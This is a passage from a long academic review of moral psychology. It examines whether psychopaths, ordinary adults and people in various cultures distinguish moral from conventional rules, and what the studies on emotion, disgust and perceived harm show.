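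Levy predicts that psychopaths will deny that some moral rules bind them if they are asked the right questions and have no reason to make a good impression. He also cites research on offenders scored with the youth version of the checklist. Those high in psychopathy could distinguish moral from conventional transgressions as a matter of meaning, but they could not reliably use authority independence to do it. They seem to have known which acts are called "moral" transgressions without knowing, or without accepting, that a teacher's permission doesn't change whether those acts are wrong. This is roughly what one would expect of the third man in the table, but it would also fit a young person who finds the permission question confusing.

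*What's wrong?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2014) returned to the moral understanding of psychopathic offenders. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that is especially useful for distinguishing between endorsing a norm and knowing about it, because it asked separate groups about each. American workers on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read moral dilemmas. The workers varied in psychopathic traits. One group said whether they personally found the action acceptable, and the other said whether society would.

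If people high in psychopathy misunderstand what society condemns, their answers should differ from other people's by about the same amount in both groups. If they understand society but have different standards of their own, the difference should appear mainly in the personal judgments. The results suggested both misunderstanding and different personal standards. Levy's amoralist differs only in his personal standards, so at best he explains half of this result. However, the participants were members of the public judging difficult dilemmas, and society's view of those is much less obvious than its view of hitting a child.

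### Dilemmas, questionnaires and the size of the gap

The moral/conventional task is one of several ways to look for a moral deficit in psychopaths. Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed the research in 2013, and others have cited their review ever since for its conclusion that the evidence is mixed. They suggested that it might be mixed because researchers often use total scores where they should look at the facets, because they study very different groups of people, and because hypothetical cases may reveal little about how people think in real life.

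Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants to quantify the disagreement. Their meta-analysis covered two kinds of measure and excluded the moral/conventional task. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. Others used tests based on Kohlberg's stages, which ask people to rank the reasons for and against, say, stealing a drug to save one's wife.

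Overall, psychopathy had a correlation of 0.14 (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22) with answers that the authors coded as signs of a deficit. Psychopathy therefore accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for Kohlberg's tests, but the correlation for Kohlberg's tests was too small to be reliable. Seven sets of unpublished results averaged only 0.03, compared with 0.18 for the published ones. The authors found no clear evidence of publication bias, but they accept that even 0.14 may be too high.

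In *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (2022), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen cites this meta-analysis as leaving open that psychopaths judge just as other people do. That goes a little too far, since the interval for the pooled result excludes zero. But he is right that a correlation of 0.14 doesn't support the common belief that psychopaths can't make moral judgments.

Even the 0.14 may not measure a moral deficit. On the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for five as the psychopathic answer. Many philosophers would give the same answer on principle, and someone who gives it may fully understand that the man on the bridge will be hurt. Marshall and colleagues remark that it is the more rational choice by some definitions.

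Few of the participants were also the kind of people the argument is about. Of the 4,376, fewer than 250 came from studies that used the PCL-R. Most of the others were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires about themselves. Results from the few PCL-R studies were inconsistent. The correlation between PCL-R scores and dilemma answers was 0.33 in a study of 48 prisoners and 0.02 in a study of 32 men.

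Maaike Cima and colleagues published that second study in 2010. They gave dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and all three groups showed a similar pattern of judgments. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. With 32 men, the study could have missed quite a large difference. Still, its conclusion fits the forced-choice result, and it locates the problem in psychopathy in motivation rather than judgment.

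In a second analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at questionnaire studies that ask people which considerations matter when they decide whether something is wrong. People higher in psychopathy gave less weight to whether anybody suffered (a correlation of −0.26), and also to fairness (−0.17), purity (−0.15) and authority (−0.14). The correlation for harm was the strongest, as one would expect from Blair's theory, but Marshall and colleagues don't treat the differences between the correlations as reliable. A slightly lower concern for all of these considerations is not clear evidence that one particular emotion is missing.

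### Normal answers with unusual reactions

If psychopaths reach ordinary verdicts in an unusual way, the difference might appear in their brains or automatic reactions. The brain research that the philosopher David Sackris reviews in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* offers little support for this. In 2009, Andrea Glenn, Adrian Raine and Robert Schug reported that people who were more psychopathic had less activity in the amygdala, the region central to Blair's later theory, while they thought about emotional moral dilemmas. But in 2016 another team found nothing abnormal there when psychopathic participants judged words such as "stealing", "charity" and "euthanasia", and attributed the problem to two other areas.

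Meta-analyses have not resolved this. One found reduced amygdala activity in psychopathy. A later one, by Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs in 2022, did not, though 16 of its 25 imaging studies were also in the earlier one. Sackris suspects that the methods of analysis explain the disagreement better than any abnormality the psychopaths share does.

In the study of words, psychopathic participants were more likely than others to call wrong things "not wrong", so they erred towards leniency, whereas Blair's men erred towards strictness. If psychopaths had a settled view that all rules are alike, one would expect them to err in the same direction each time. It seems more likely that the direction depends on the situation and on what they think the researcher wants, although euthanasia is more contested than hitting a child.

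Sackris goes further and argues that people have only a general capacity for judgment, with no separate capacity for moral judgment, so nobody could lose the moral part and keep the rest. This is a reasonable objection to Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who compared psychopaths to colour-blind people and whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern diagnosis. It has less force against Blair, because a weak response to distress is a general feature of how psychopaths react to people, and his account doesn't require a separate moral faculty that this weak response damages.

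Cleckley's comparison can help explain how a psychopath might pass the forced-choice test. A colour-blind driver stops at red lights because he knows that red is at the top. He drives like anyone else at an ordinary junction, so an observer would have to rearrange the lights to detect his colour blindness.

Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-authored the forced-choice study, has since tried something like this. He now holds that psychopaths lack something central to moral understanding. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, he describes experiments in which he and his collaborators gave prisoners a priming task, a method psychologists also use to study unconscious racial bias. A word such as "murder" appears just before the prisoner has to respond to something else, and the researchers measure how much the word shifts his response in a negative direction. The effect takes less than a second, so it is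 hard to fake.

Prisoners low in psychopathy showed the expected pull. In those high in psychopathy, the pull was much weaker or absent for moral wrongs, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths "can state moral rules, but they do not appreciate them." He thinks this should count in court, because many legal definitions of insanity depend on whether a defendant could appreciate that his act was wrong, which requires more than knowing it.

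His two positions are compatible, since a man can know that murder is wrong without reacting to the word. But the priming result can be used for or against sentimentalism. A sentimentalist will say that the reaction is what makes a moral judgment genuine, so the psychopath's correct answers aren't genuine moral judgments. An opponent will say that men who lack the reaction can still tell moral from conventional violations, so drawing the distinction doesn't require it. The opponent has the better case about the task itself. To resist it, a sentimentalist has to give up the claim that the task measures moral judgment, and Blair's study counted as evidence for sentimentalism because of that claim.

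The men reacted normally to other unpleasant things. This counts in favour of Sinnott-Armstrong's view, because it means they weren't simply slow, inattentive or indifferent to everything. It fits less well with Blair's later theory that psychopaths have a broader difficulty in attaching bad value to things.

### The deficit that survives

The evidence no longer supports the claim that psychopaths can't tell moral rules from conventions. People with strong psychopathic traits do seem to give less weight to what a victim goes through, and this affects their judgments most when an act is wrong mainly because of the victim's feelings.

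The best evidence for this comes from *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, in which Elise Cardinale and Abigail Marsh asked separately about frightening people and hurting them. A threat, for example, can frighten someone without physically hurting them. People higher in psychopathy judged it more acceptable to frighten someone, but their judgments about physical harm differed little from other people's. Cardinale and Marsh argue that someone who lacks the usual emotional response can still reason from a familiar rule against hurting people, but that such reasoning helps little when the only harm is the other person's fear.

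If that is right, the usual items may be poorly suited to finding the deficit. Hitting and hair-pulling are physical harms, and children are told repeatedly that they are wrong. A forced-choice version with threats and intimidation as the moral items would be a fairer test of Blair's idea. People could rely less on rules they had learned, and those who respond weakly to fear should do worse.

Stories about accidents are another way to test moral judgment without an obvious rule to apply. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked psychopathic and other offenders to judge stories that varied what a person intended and what actually happened. The groups differed on accidental harm, which the psychopaths judged more permissible. Nobody in the accident stories means any harm, so the main reason to object is that someone got hurt, and the psychopaths appear to have given that less weight. Another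 possible reading is that they were being fairer to the person who caused the accident. Young and colleagues cite the forced-choice study, then still in press, as a reason to revise the older view of psychopaths and the moral/conventional distinction.

*Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show a broader array of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with such traits. The researchers are unsure why. Moral reasoning may mature late in these people, or they may get better at saying what others want to hear. The first explanation suggests that people with weak emotions can learn to reason about morality, though slowly. The second raises the familiar concern that prisoners may give answers that make them look reformed.

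Larsen proposes that a partial loss of emotion should produce a partial change in moral judgment. The evidence shows that psychopaths have reduced emotion, for instance a weaker fear response, but never a complete absence of it. Larsen argues that researchers mistakenly assume that psychopaths have no emotions, predict that they will make no proper moral judgments, and then give up the emotional theory when the prediction fails. Larsen's proposal agrees with the small correlations that Marshall and colleagues found, and with judgments that shift for fear and accidents but not for hitting.

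If a weak emotional response is enough for someone to learn that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, then psychopaths who pass the task are not evidence against sentimentalism. But Blair's study didn't test what happens without emotion either, which is a problem for sentimentalists. A boy who felt a quarter of the usual distress when his sister cried could have learned the same lesson after seeing her cry four times as often. Testing whether anyone can tell moral rules from conventions with no emotion at all would require a respondent who has none.

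## The guest who spits in his glass: does emotion or perceived harm draw the line?

People with psychopathy still have some emotion, so studying them can't settle whether the moral/conventional distinction depends on it. Shaun Nichols, the philosopher who raised the earthquake objection against Blair, tested ordinary people with a rule that protects nobody from injury but arouses strong feelings when broken. If strong feelings make a rule more than a convention, people should say that breaking this one is wrong even with permission.

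### Nichols's two experiments

Nichols thinks that people learn rules from parents and others around them. A child learns "don't hit" and "don't wear pyjamas to school" in much the same way, and she knows from the rules alone that both acts are wrong. But the thought of hitting also upsets her, because somebody suffers, while the thought of wearing pyjamas to school doesn't. According to Nichols, this is why she answers the permission question differently for the two acts. His theory also explains why people don't judge earthquakes to be wrong, since earthquakes upset people but break no rule.

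Nichols needed an emotion simple enough for a four-year-old. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had proposed that an act is morally wrong if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him. Nichols objected that children don't understand guilt until about seven, yet they pass the moral/conventional task by four. His objection assumes, as he accepted, that passing the task shows a basic capacity for moral judgment.

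Nichols chose disgust as the emotion to study in *Norms with feeling* (2002). In one story, a dinner party guest called Bill spits into his glass of water and then drinks it. Nichols asked participants whether this would be OK if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone at their table could spit in their food or drink. They also judged standard moral violations, such as hitting, and conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas to school.

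Participants considered the disgusting acts more serious than the conventional ones and were less willing to accept them if the hosts allowed them. They judged the disgusting acts much as they judged hitting, but their reasons concerned disgust rather than harm. The philosopher Joshua May points out in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (2018) that the sample was small and the differences slight.

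In the second experiment, participants also filled in a questionnaire about how easily things disgust them. Those who scored high rated the disgusting acts as more serious and were less likely to say that the hosts could make them acceptable. This is better evidence for the theory than the first experiment, because everyone here judged the same acts, whereas spitting and pyjamas differ in many ways besides disgust. But Nichols didn't make anybody more disgusted, so some other difference between squeamish people and the rest could explain the result.

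May adds that the two groups did not differ in how permissible they found the acts, and he regards permissibility as the core of moral judgment. This objection is weak here because people call both kinds of violation wrong. Nichols predicted and found a difference in whether people thought permission would make an act acceptable.

### Did the other guests mind?

Nichols assumed that Bill's spitting hurt nobody, but he didn't ask participants whether they agreed. Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked participants whether Bill's action had negatively affected anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71 percent said it had affected the other guests. These participants were more likely than the rest to say Bill should not spit even if the host allowed it.

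This is a different explanation of why the host's permission matters so little. A host can waive the rule against spitting, but he can't stop the other guests from feeling sick. The explanation still involves emotion, but the emotion is the guests', and the person judging Bill doesn't have to share it. Someone who had never felt disgust could know that people hate watching someone spit at dinner, and condemn Bill for that reason.

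Royzman, Leeman and Baron also suspected that Nichols's stories had influenced people's answers to his questionnaire. Someone who has just condemned Bill may describe herself as easily disgusted, to be consistent. They therefore gave the questionnaire two weeks before the stories and used a much larger sample. They asked whether the act would still be wrong if no social norm forbade it, or in another country where people thought it was fine. They called a judgment "socially transcendent" if the person still considered the act wrong under such changes. The term roughly combines two separate measures, authority independence and generalizability.

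Disgust sensitivity did not predict whether people thought the act would still be wrong. Only their ratings of the act's harm correlated with that judgment.

The comparison was somewhat biased against disgust. The harm ratings concerned the story itself, so people presumably gave them in the same session as their verdicts, and someone who has condemned Bill may exaggerate the harm to justify herself. The researchers had removed this kind of bias from the disgust measure. A general questionnaire is also a crude measure of how disgusted a person feels about one glass of water. But Nichols relied on the same kind of questionnaire, and his result didn't replicate with better timing and a larger sample, so his second experiment no longer gives the theory much support.

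In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray report three later studies in which people condemned disgusting acts more when they saw them as harmful. Once the researchers accounted for perceived harm, the link between disgust and condemnation often disappeared, even for acts that seem to harm nobody. This would happen if perceived harm, rather than disgust, led people to condemn the acts. It would also happen if disgust led people to see harm, which then led them to condemn the acts, so emotion could still start the process.

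To find out whether emotion or perceived harm comes first, researchers have to change one and observe the other. T. M. Madden came close to doing this for harm in 1992, by asking Hindu priests who believed that the actions of the living can damage the souls of the dead to imagine that they could not. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011), in *When sentimental rules collide*, report that the priests who agreed to imagine this tended to stop judging the acts in question morally wrong. This evidence is suggestive, but those priests may already have held their beliefs less firmly than the others.

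Many more researchers have manipulated disgust by seating people at filthy desks, exposing them to foul smells or giving them bitter drinks, and have then asked them how wrong various acts are. May describes a meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin that combined 51 such experiments with more than 5,000 participants. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, about 54 percent of the disgusted participants would judge more harshly than the average undisgusted one, compared with 50 percent if disgust had no effect. The unpublished experiments showed no effect, and according to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, the overall effect disappears after correction for publication bias.

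This is strong evidence against the idea that any bad feeling makes people moralise. It bears less on Nichols's theory, because his participants felt disgust at the act they were judging, not at a dirty desk. Most of these experiments also measured how wrong an act seemed, whereas he cared whether permission made it acceptable.

### When two feelings conflict

Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman tested the theory differently, by setting two emotional rules against each other. In one story, Meg and her twin brother Dave are hiking when she has a fit that will almost certainly paralyse her. She has broken her vial of medicine, and the only other way to trigger in time the hormone she needs is for Dave to have sex with her. Dave refuses, and she is paralysed.

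The rule against incest draws on disgust, while the duty to help a sister draws on sympathy. The researchers reasoned that, on Nichols's view, people should follow the rule backed by the stronger feeling. Someone with normal disgust but no sympathy, such as a psychopath, should then approve of Dave's refusal. Someone with plenty of sympathy but no disgust should think he ought to have agreed.

Across three studies, how bad people thought the consequences were on each side predicted their verdicts well, but the strength of their feelings did not. Nichols could accept that people weigh consequences when they see both rules as moral, since he never said how they resolve conflicts between rules. How bad paralysis seems may also depend partly on how sorry people feel for Meg. The result is stronger evidence against the cruder view that the strongest feeling dictates the verdict.

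The same paper cites research on young people that complicates Blair's case. In a 1999 study, Blair found that children with psychopathic tendencies responded very weakly to other people's distress but still distinguished moral from conventional violations, including on the question about authority. They also mentioned harm about as often as other children. In 2010, Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam found that the emotional features of psychopathy in juvenile offenders were not significantly related to performance on the task. Blair's studies of 1997 and 2001 had found a deficit in similar children, so the evidence from children is mixed.

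### Pyjamas in country A

If people classify violations by the harm they see, it is unclear why anyone over-classifies. Wearing pyjamas to the office might bother colleagues, but only because they expect ordinary clothes. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, call this contingent harm, because it depends on a social norm that people could change. Driving on the left in the United States is far more dangerous, but that danger also exists only because everyone else drives on the right. Torturing a puppy does intrinsic harm, since the puppy suffers whatever the norm is.

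A person has to set aside the norm she lives with and imagine its effects gone to see that wearing pyjamas would be fine under another norm. Royzman and his co-authors predicted that people who are bad at this would still call wearing pyjamas wrong. How well someone imagines a different society shouldn't affect their judgment of theft or harming puppies, because the victim suffers there too.

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures reflective thinking with three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the main study, 572 American adults took the test and judged several acts. For each act, they were asked to imagine a foreign "country A" where everyone had come together and decided that such behaviour was OK.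 They then said whether the act would be wrong for someone who grew up and lived there.

| Act | Average wrongness at home (0 to 100) | Said it would still be wrong in country A | Correlation between reflection score and "still wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing pyjamas to work | 57 | 19.6% | −0.14 |
| Adult siblings kissing passionately in secret | 82 | 64.3% | −0.17 |
| A poor man keeping the cash from a rich man's lost wallet | 76 | 64.5% | −0.06 |
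| Selling fake concert tickets | 93 | 84.4% | 0.00 |

As predicted, people with low reflection scores were more likely to say that the pyjamas and the kissing would still be wrong. Reflection made no reliable difference for the wallet and the tickets. The results for the pyjamas and the kissing remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, politics and how wrong each person considered the act at home.

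Careless reading can't fully explain the low scorers' answers. Careless answers to a yes-or-no question push the results towards an even split. That would raise the figure for pyjamas, which few people condemned, and lower the figure for kissing, which most people condemned, but low scorers condemned both more often.

The effects are small, however. A correlation of −0.17 accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in people's answers. A second study with 126 people replicated the result for kissing but not the one for pyjamas, perhaps because only about 17 of them said that pyjamas would still be wrong. Nearly two thirds of the main sample condemned the kissing siblings in country A. Poor reflection explains little of that, so many of these people must have seen intrinsic harm in the kissing or condemned it for a reason the harm account leaves out.

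The main study also manipulated disgust. Before judging, some participants looked at pictures of faeces and vomit or followed written prompts to imagine consuming something unpleasant, while others imagined eating a plain cracker. The procedure made people feel disgusted but changed none of their moral answers. Unlike most experiments of this kind, this one included a question about a different norm, so it comes closer to testing Nichols's claim. However, the disgust was still unrelated to the acts being judged.

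Reasoning and emotion may also interact. *Feeling and thinking*, a University of Alabama thesis, combined disgusting scenarios with questionnaires on disgust and moral development. It reports that cognitive moral development contributed to people's judgments and changed how emotion affected the moral/conventional distinction. Eggers (2022) reviews the wider evidence in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* and finds no compelling case that emotion is necessary or sufficient.

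### A reasoner without emotion

The competing theories make different predictions about someone who has no emotions. The table assumes that this person has learned the usual rules and can reason well.

| If people draw the distinction by | Hitting, when a teacher allows it | Spitting in a glass, when the host allows it | Pyjamas at school, when a teacher allows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling emotion as they judge | Fine | Fine | Fine |
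| Using what emotion taught them in childhood: a person who never had emotion | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Using what emotion taught them in childhood: a person who lost it as an adult | Still wrong | Still wrong | Fine |
| Seeing harm and imagining the norm gone | Still wrong | Still wrong if the guests mind | Fine |

People who suffer brain damage as adults help distinguish the first view from the second. May cites evidence that such damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in processing emotion, mainly impairs motivation and leaves moral judgment largely intact. That counts against the view that people need to feel something each time they make a moral judgment, though the damage blunts emotion without eliminating it.

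May is more sympathetic to a role for emotion in childhood. Small children can't attend to everything or reason very well, and he suggests that emotion directs their attention to what matters, such as a playmate who is crying. If that is all emotion does, something else could do it for a language model, such as text in which people who condemn an assault keep mentioning the victim. But if a child has to feel distress to understand what is wrong with hurting people, no amount of text would give a model that understanding.

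The harm account also has a gap. In Turiel's description, a child who sees another child pushed off a swing connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt. She compares this with what would have happened without the push, prefers the outcome in which nobody gets hurt, and concludes that people ought not to push. But Turiel doesn't explain why she prefers that outcome, and her conclusion doesn't follow logically from her preference. A sentimentalist will say that sympathy fills the gap. Royzman, Leeman and Baron suggest instead that evolution gave humans something like the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, a built-in ban on harming people that no authority can lift.

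So even theorists who leave emotion out of the judgment appeal to felt pain or human evolution to explain how humans learn to make it. A reasoner with neither would need another source for its concern about harm. The harm account predicts that it would pass the task once it had that concern.

The theories also predict different mistakes for such a reasoner. If it fails because it lacks emotion, it should be too lenient and accept hitting when a teacher permits it. If it fails because it can't imagine a different norm, it should be too strict and condemn pyjamas even when the teacher permits them. Blair's psychopaths were too strict, as were the four-year-olds in Yucel's experiment and the fifth of American adults who condemned pyjamas in country A. Their errors look more like trouble with the permission question than indifference to victims, although none of these groups was free of emotion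 and the psychopaths may have wanted to look reformed.

A story about something disgusting but harmless would make a better test than hitting and pyjamas. Suppose Bill spits in his glass at a dinner where every guest does the same and nobody minds. On Nichols's theory, people who find this revolting should still tend to call it wrong, whereas on the harm account they should call it acceptable. On either theory, a reasoner without emotion should call it acceptable. A second story, about selling fake concert tickets, would then show whether that reasoner had any grasp of harm, because selling them isn't revolting but cheats people whatever the local norm is.

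If a reasoner without emotion got such cases right, it would be a problem for Nichols, because he used success on the task as evidence of moral judgment when he argued against Gibbard. He might answer that the reasoner has emotion in some weaker sense. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) divide affect into gut feelings, such as a churning stomach, and appraisals, such as rating something as disgusting. A reasoner with no body could still make appraisals. But if "disgusting" means only that the act would revolt the people at the table, the appraisal is a belief about how the act affects them, and Nichols's theory becomes hard to distinguish from the harm account.

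## Whipping, slavery and harmless taboos: does the task measure moral judgment?

Nichols and his critics disagree about why people say hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but both sides treat that answer as a sign of moral judgment. This assumes that people give the same answer about other serious harms but not about acts they consider harmless. Critics of the task have tested both assumptions and found many exceptions to each.

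### Harms outside the playground

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, noticed that the harmful acts in earlier studies, even Blair's, were all things a child might do at school. Adults argue about other harms. News stories about detainees at the US base at Guantanamo Bay had given Kelly and colleagues the impression that many people accept harsh treatment if the authorities approve it.

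They surveyed 1,635 adults online, most of them in the United States. Each person read two versions of one story and said whether the act in each was OK and how bad it was. In one story, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other. In another story, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses commandos during mock interrogations, a practice that often leaves trainees with injuries lasting a week or more.

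| Harmful act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Permission affected judgments of all six acts. For four of them, most people still said the act was not OK when nobody had prohibited it, so the classic pattern held for the majority. It did not hold for the commandos or for hitting, which is awkward because hitting is Turiel's standard example. The 52 percent figure for hitting suggests that people did not picture an unprovoked attack.

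A weakness of the stories, however, is that someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking may still object to a teacher who breaks the law by doing it. That person's answer will change if spanking is allowed, because they objected to the disobedience, not the harm. Stich, Fessler and Kelly (2009), in *On the Morality of Harm*, reply that they designed some stories this way to test the claim that people give the moral pattern of answers about any act they consider both wrong and harmful, whatever their reason for thinking it wrong. Their results refute that claim, but most people who use the task need only a narrower one, that someone who thinks an act is wrong because it hurts a person will still think it wrong when an authority allows it.

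Kelly and colleagues also varied time and place. In one story, an officer on a cargo ship gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch, either 300 years ago or in 2004. About half the participants accepted the whipping in the past, and only about a tenth accepted the modern one. But the older version adds that no law forbade whipping and that almost everyone thought it appropriate, so some participants may have been excusing an officer who knew no better rather than approving of the whipping. Eleven percent said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 percent said it was OK in the American South. Around nine in ten people therefore rejected slavery in each setting, though Kelly and colleagues call the difference dramatic.

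The last pair of stories tested Nichols's theory that strong feeling makes people treat a rule as more than a convention. Participants imagined a funeral where the mourners ate parts of their dead relative. 74 percent accepted this in a foreign culture, but only 56 percent accepted it among a group in Northern California. So at least two in five of those who condemned the Californians did not condemn the foreigners, although the ritual should be equally disgusting in both places. This is evidence against Nichols's theory if the story disgusted participants, which Kelly and colleagues assumed but did not measure.

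### Did the commandos agree to it?

In 2009, Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza repeated five of the comparisons and asked people to explain their answers. As before, about half thought that abusing trainees was fine if the army authorised it. But the share who condemned the modern whipping and accepted the old one fell from 41 percent to 16 percent, and the share whose verdict on whipping changed with permission fell from 17.5 percent to 3 percent. Stich and colleagues suggest that the smaller samples might explain the gap, since the repeat had only a fifth to a sixth as many people per story. However, about 35 people still judged the old and modern whippings, and in a sample of that size chance would rarely produce a difference as large as 16 against 41 percent.

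People who let permission change their verdict often mentioned that the victim had consented or that the harm was useful. Sousa and his co-authors proposed that people give the moral pattern of answers about a harmful act when they think it is unjust or violates someone's rights. *Folk Moral Objectivism* later reported experiments that support this proposal, in which people were much more likely to consider a harmful act objectively wrong, and wrong everywhere, if it involved injustice.

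The philosopher Edouard Machery (2012) disagrees in *Delineating the Moral Domain*. He argues that people who accept a harm will usually say it is useful, so if such cases don't count against Turiel, nothing could. His example is torture, which is harmful and violates the victim's rights. Most people think torture is wrong, but a minority accept it when the authorities approve.

He is right about torture, but the commandos' case is different. A soldier who volunteers for a course that officially includes beatings has arguably agreed to them, but he hasn't agreed to beatings the Pentagon has banned. Official permission therefore affects whether beating him wrongs him, much as the rules of boxing affect whether a punch is an assault. A prisoner under interrogation hasn't agreed to be tortured, even if the government allows it. Someone who treats the two cases differently is thinking about harm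 more carefully than someone who condemns both.

Stich and colleagues have a better objection to the proposal about rights. Some rights are local. When Stich and colleagues wrote, a 15-year-old who passed the test had a right to a driving licence in New Zealand but not in India, and New Zealand's parliament could have abolished that right. Sousa and his co-authors must therefore mean universal rights that no authority can remove. But to be consistent, anyone who thinks an act violates such a right must say it is wrong everywhere, no matter who permits it. The proposal then amounts to little more than the claim that people are consistent, and it would apply equally to harmless acts that violate such a right. If so, a respondent could pass the task because she believes in inalienable rights, without thinking about the victim's pain.

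### Seven societies

Most of this evidence came from Americans. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) interviewed 237 adults in five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, in a Ukrainian village, and in two Californian cities. The interviewers read out seven stories about obvious wrongs: theft, wife-beating, injuring a friend in revenge for an accident, cheating at market, spreading a false rumour, bribing a witness, and rape. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that an important local person had called it "not bad", or that it happened long ago or far away.

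In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad if they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and the other three showed weaker trends in that direction. Ratings shifted a lot among the Ukrainian villagers, less among the Californians, and rather little among the Fijian villagers. Fessler and colleagues argue that evolution should have made people care more about wrongs nearby, because condemning a neighbour can deter him and improve one's own reputation, while condemning a distant stranger does neither. They call this tendency moral parochialism. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports the same tendency in Los Angeles and Seoul.

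Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, objected that only a minority of participants had lowered their ratings, and only a minority had gone from calling an act wrong to calling it acceptable. They also thought the researchers should have asked only whether each act was wrong, not how wrong it was. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, answered that their theory predicts weaker condemnation of distant wrongs and does not require anybody to approve of them. When they recoded the ratings as bad or not bad, the effect remained overall and in six of the seven societies. Among people who changed their ratings, those who became more lenient outnumbered those who became stricter, on average, by more than four to one for authority, nine to one for time and eleven to one for distance.

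Those ratios are less impressive than they look. The scale had only two grades of condemnation, "bad" and "extremely bad", and about 95 percent of the first ratings were one or the other. Anyone who began at "extremely bad" could only become more lenient, so even careless answers would produce more lenient changes than strict ones. The scale does not so easily explain the differences between societies, or why distance affected some stories much more than others.

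The reply understates how much Piazza and Sousa's objection matters for the moral/conventional task, because the criterion judgments record only whether an act is still wrong. A woman who calls a local rape "extremely bad" and a distant one "bad" has shown parochialism, but she has also given the moral answer, since she judges both acts wrong. The seven-society study is good evidence that distance and authority weaken condemnation, but much weaker evidence that people treat rules against rape or theft as conventions.

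### Haircuts, chicken and fish

Other researchers looked for the opposite exception, acts that people treat as moral violations although nobody gets hurt. In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues compared orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, in eastern India, with Americans living near the University of Chicago. Both groups treated kicking a sleeping dog as a moral wrong. The Americans saw nothing wrong with a man having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father died, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indians considered both acts serious and gave the moral pattern of answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shweder found almost nothing that his Indian participants regarded as mere convention.

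Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indians did see harm. They believed that if a son eats chicken so soon, his father's soul will not receive salvation. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that arouses a widow's sexual appetite and may lead her to have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this view, both groups base morality on harm but disagree about the facts. The reply is strong, and it fits the evidence that the Hindu priests tended to stop condemning such acts once they imagined that the dead were beyond harm.

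The reply also showed that researchers have to ask people whether they see a victim. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) did this in *Affect, Culture, and Morality*, when they asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it, and about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. Many participants condemned such acts while agreeing that nobody was hurt. People in Recife, the poorer Brazilian city, moralised more than people in Philadelphia, but social class made a much bigger difference than location. Poorer people moralised more in all three cities.

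Haidt and his co-authors did not run Turiel's test, however. They asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, a question Turiel's school rejects because people also punish breaches of convention. They also asked whether the custom would be acceptable in another country where it was common, which does measure generalizability. They did not ask whether the acts would be acceptable if an authority allowed them, although *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) cites the study as showing that poorer participants thought the acts wrong independently of authority.

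Royzman, Landy and Goodwin offered a different explanation of the class difference. They suspected that poverty impairs the reflection needed to imagine a society with other norms. But they did not compare richer and poorer people, so this is a guess about Haidt's participants.

Turiel's own research provides a cleaner exception. In 1991 he, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb asked American students about killing and rape, and about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest. Many who objected to abortion or pornography mentioned harm, as Turiel would expect. But a substantial number said that incest was wrong, in other countries too, and that no law or custom could make it acceptable. They typically explained that it was abnormal or unnatural, or that it went against religion or tradition, rather than citing harm, justice or rights.

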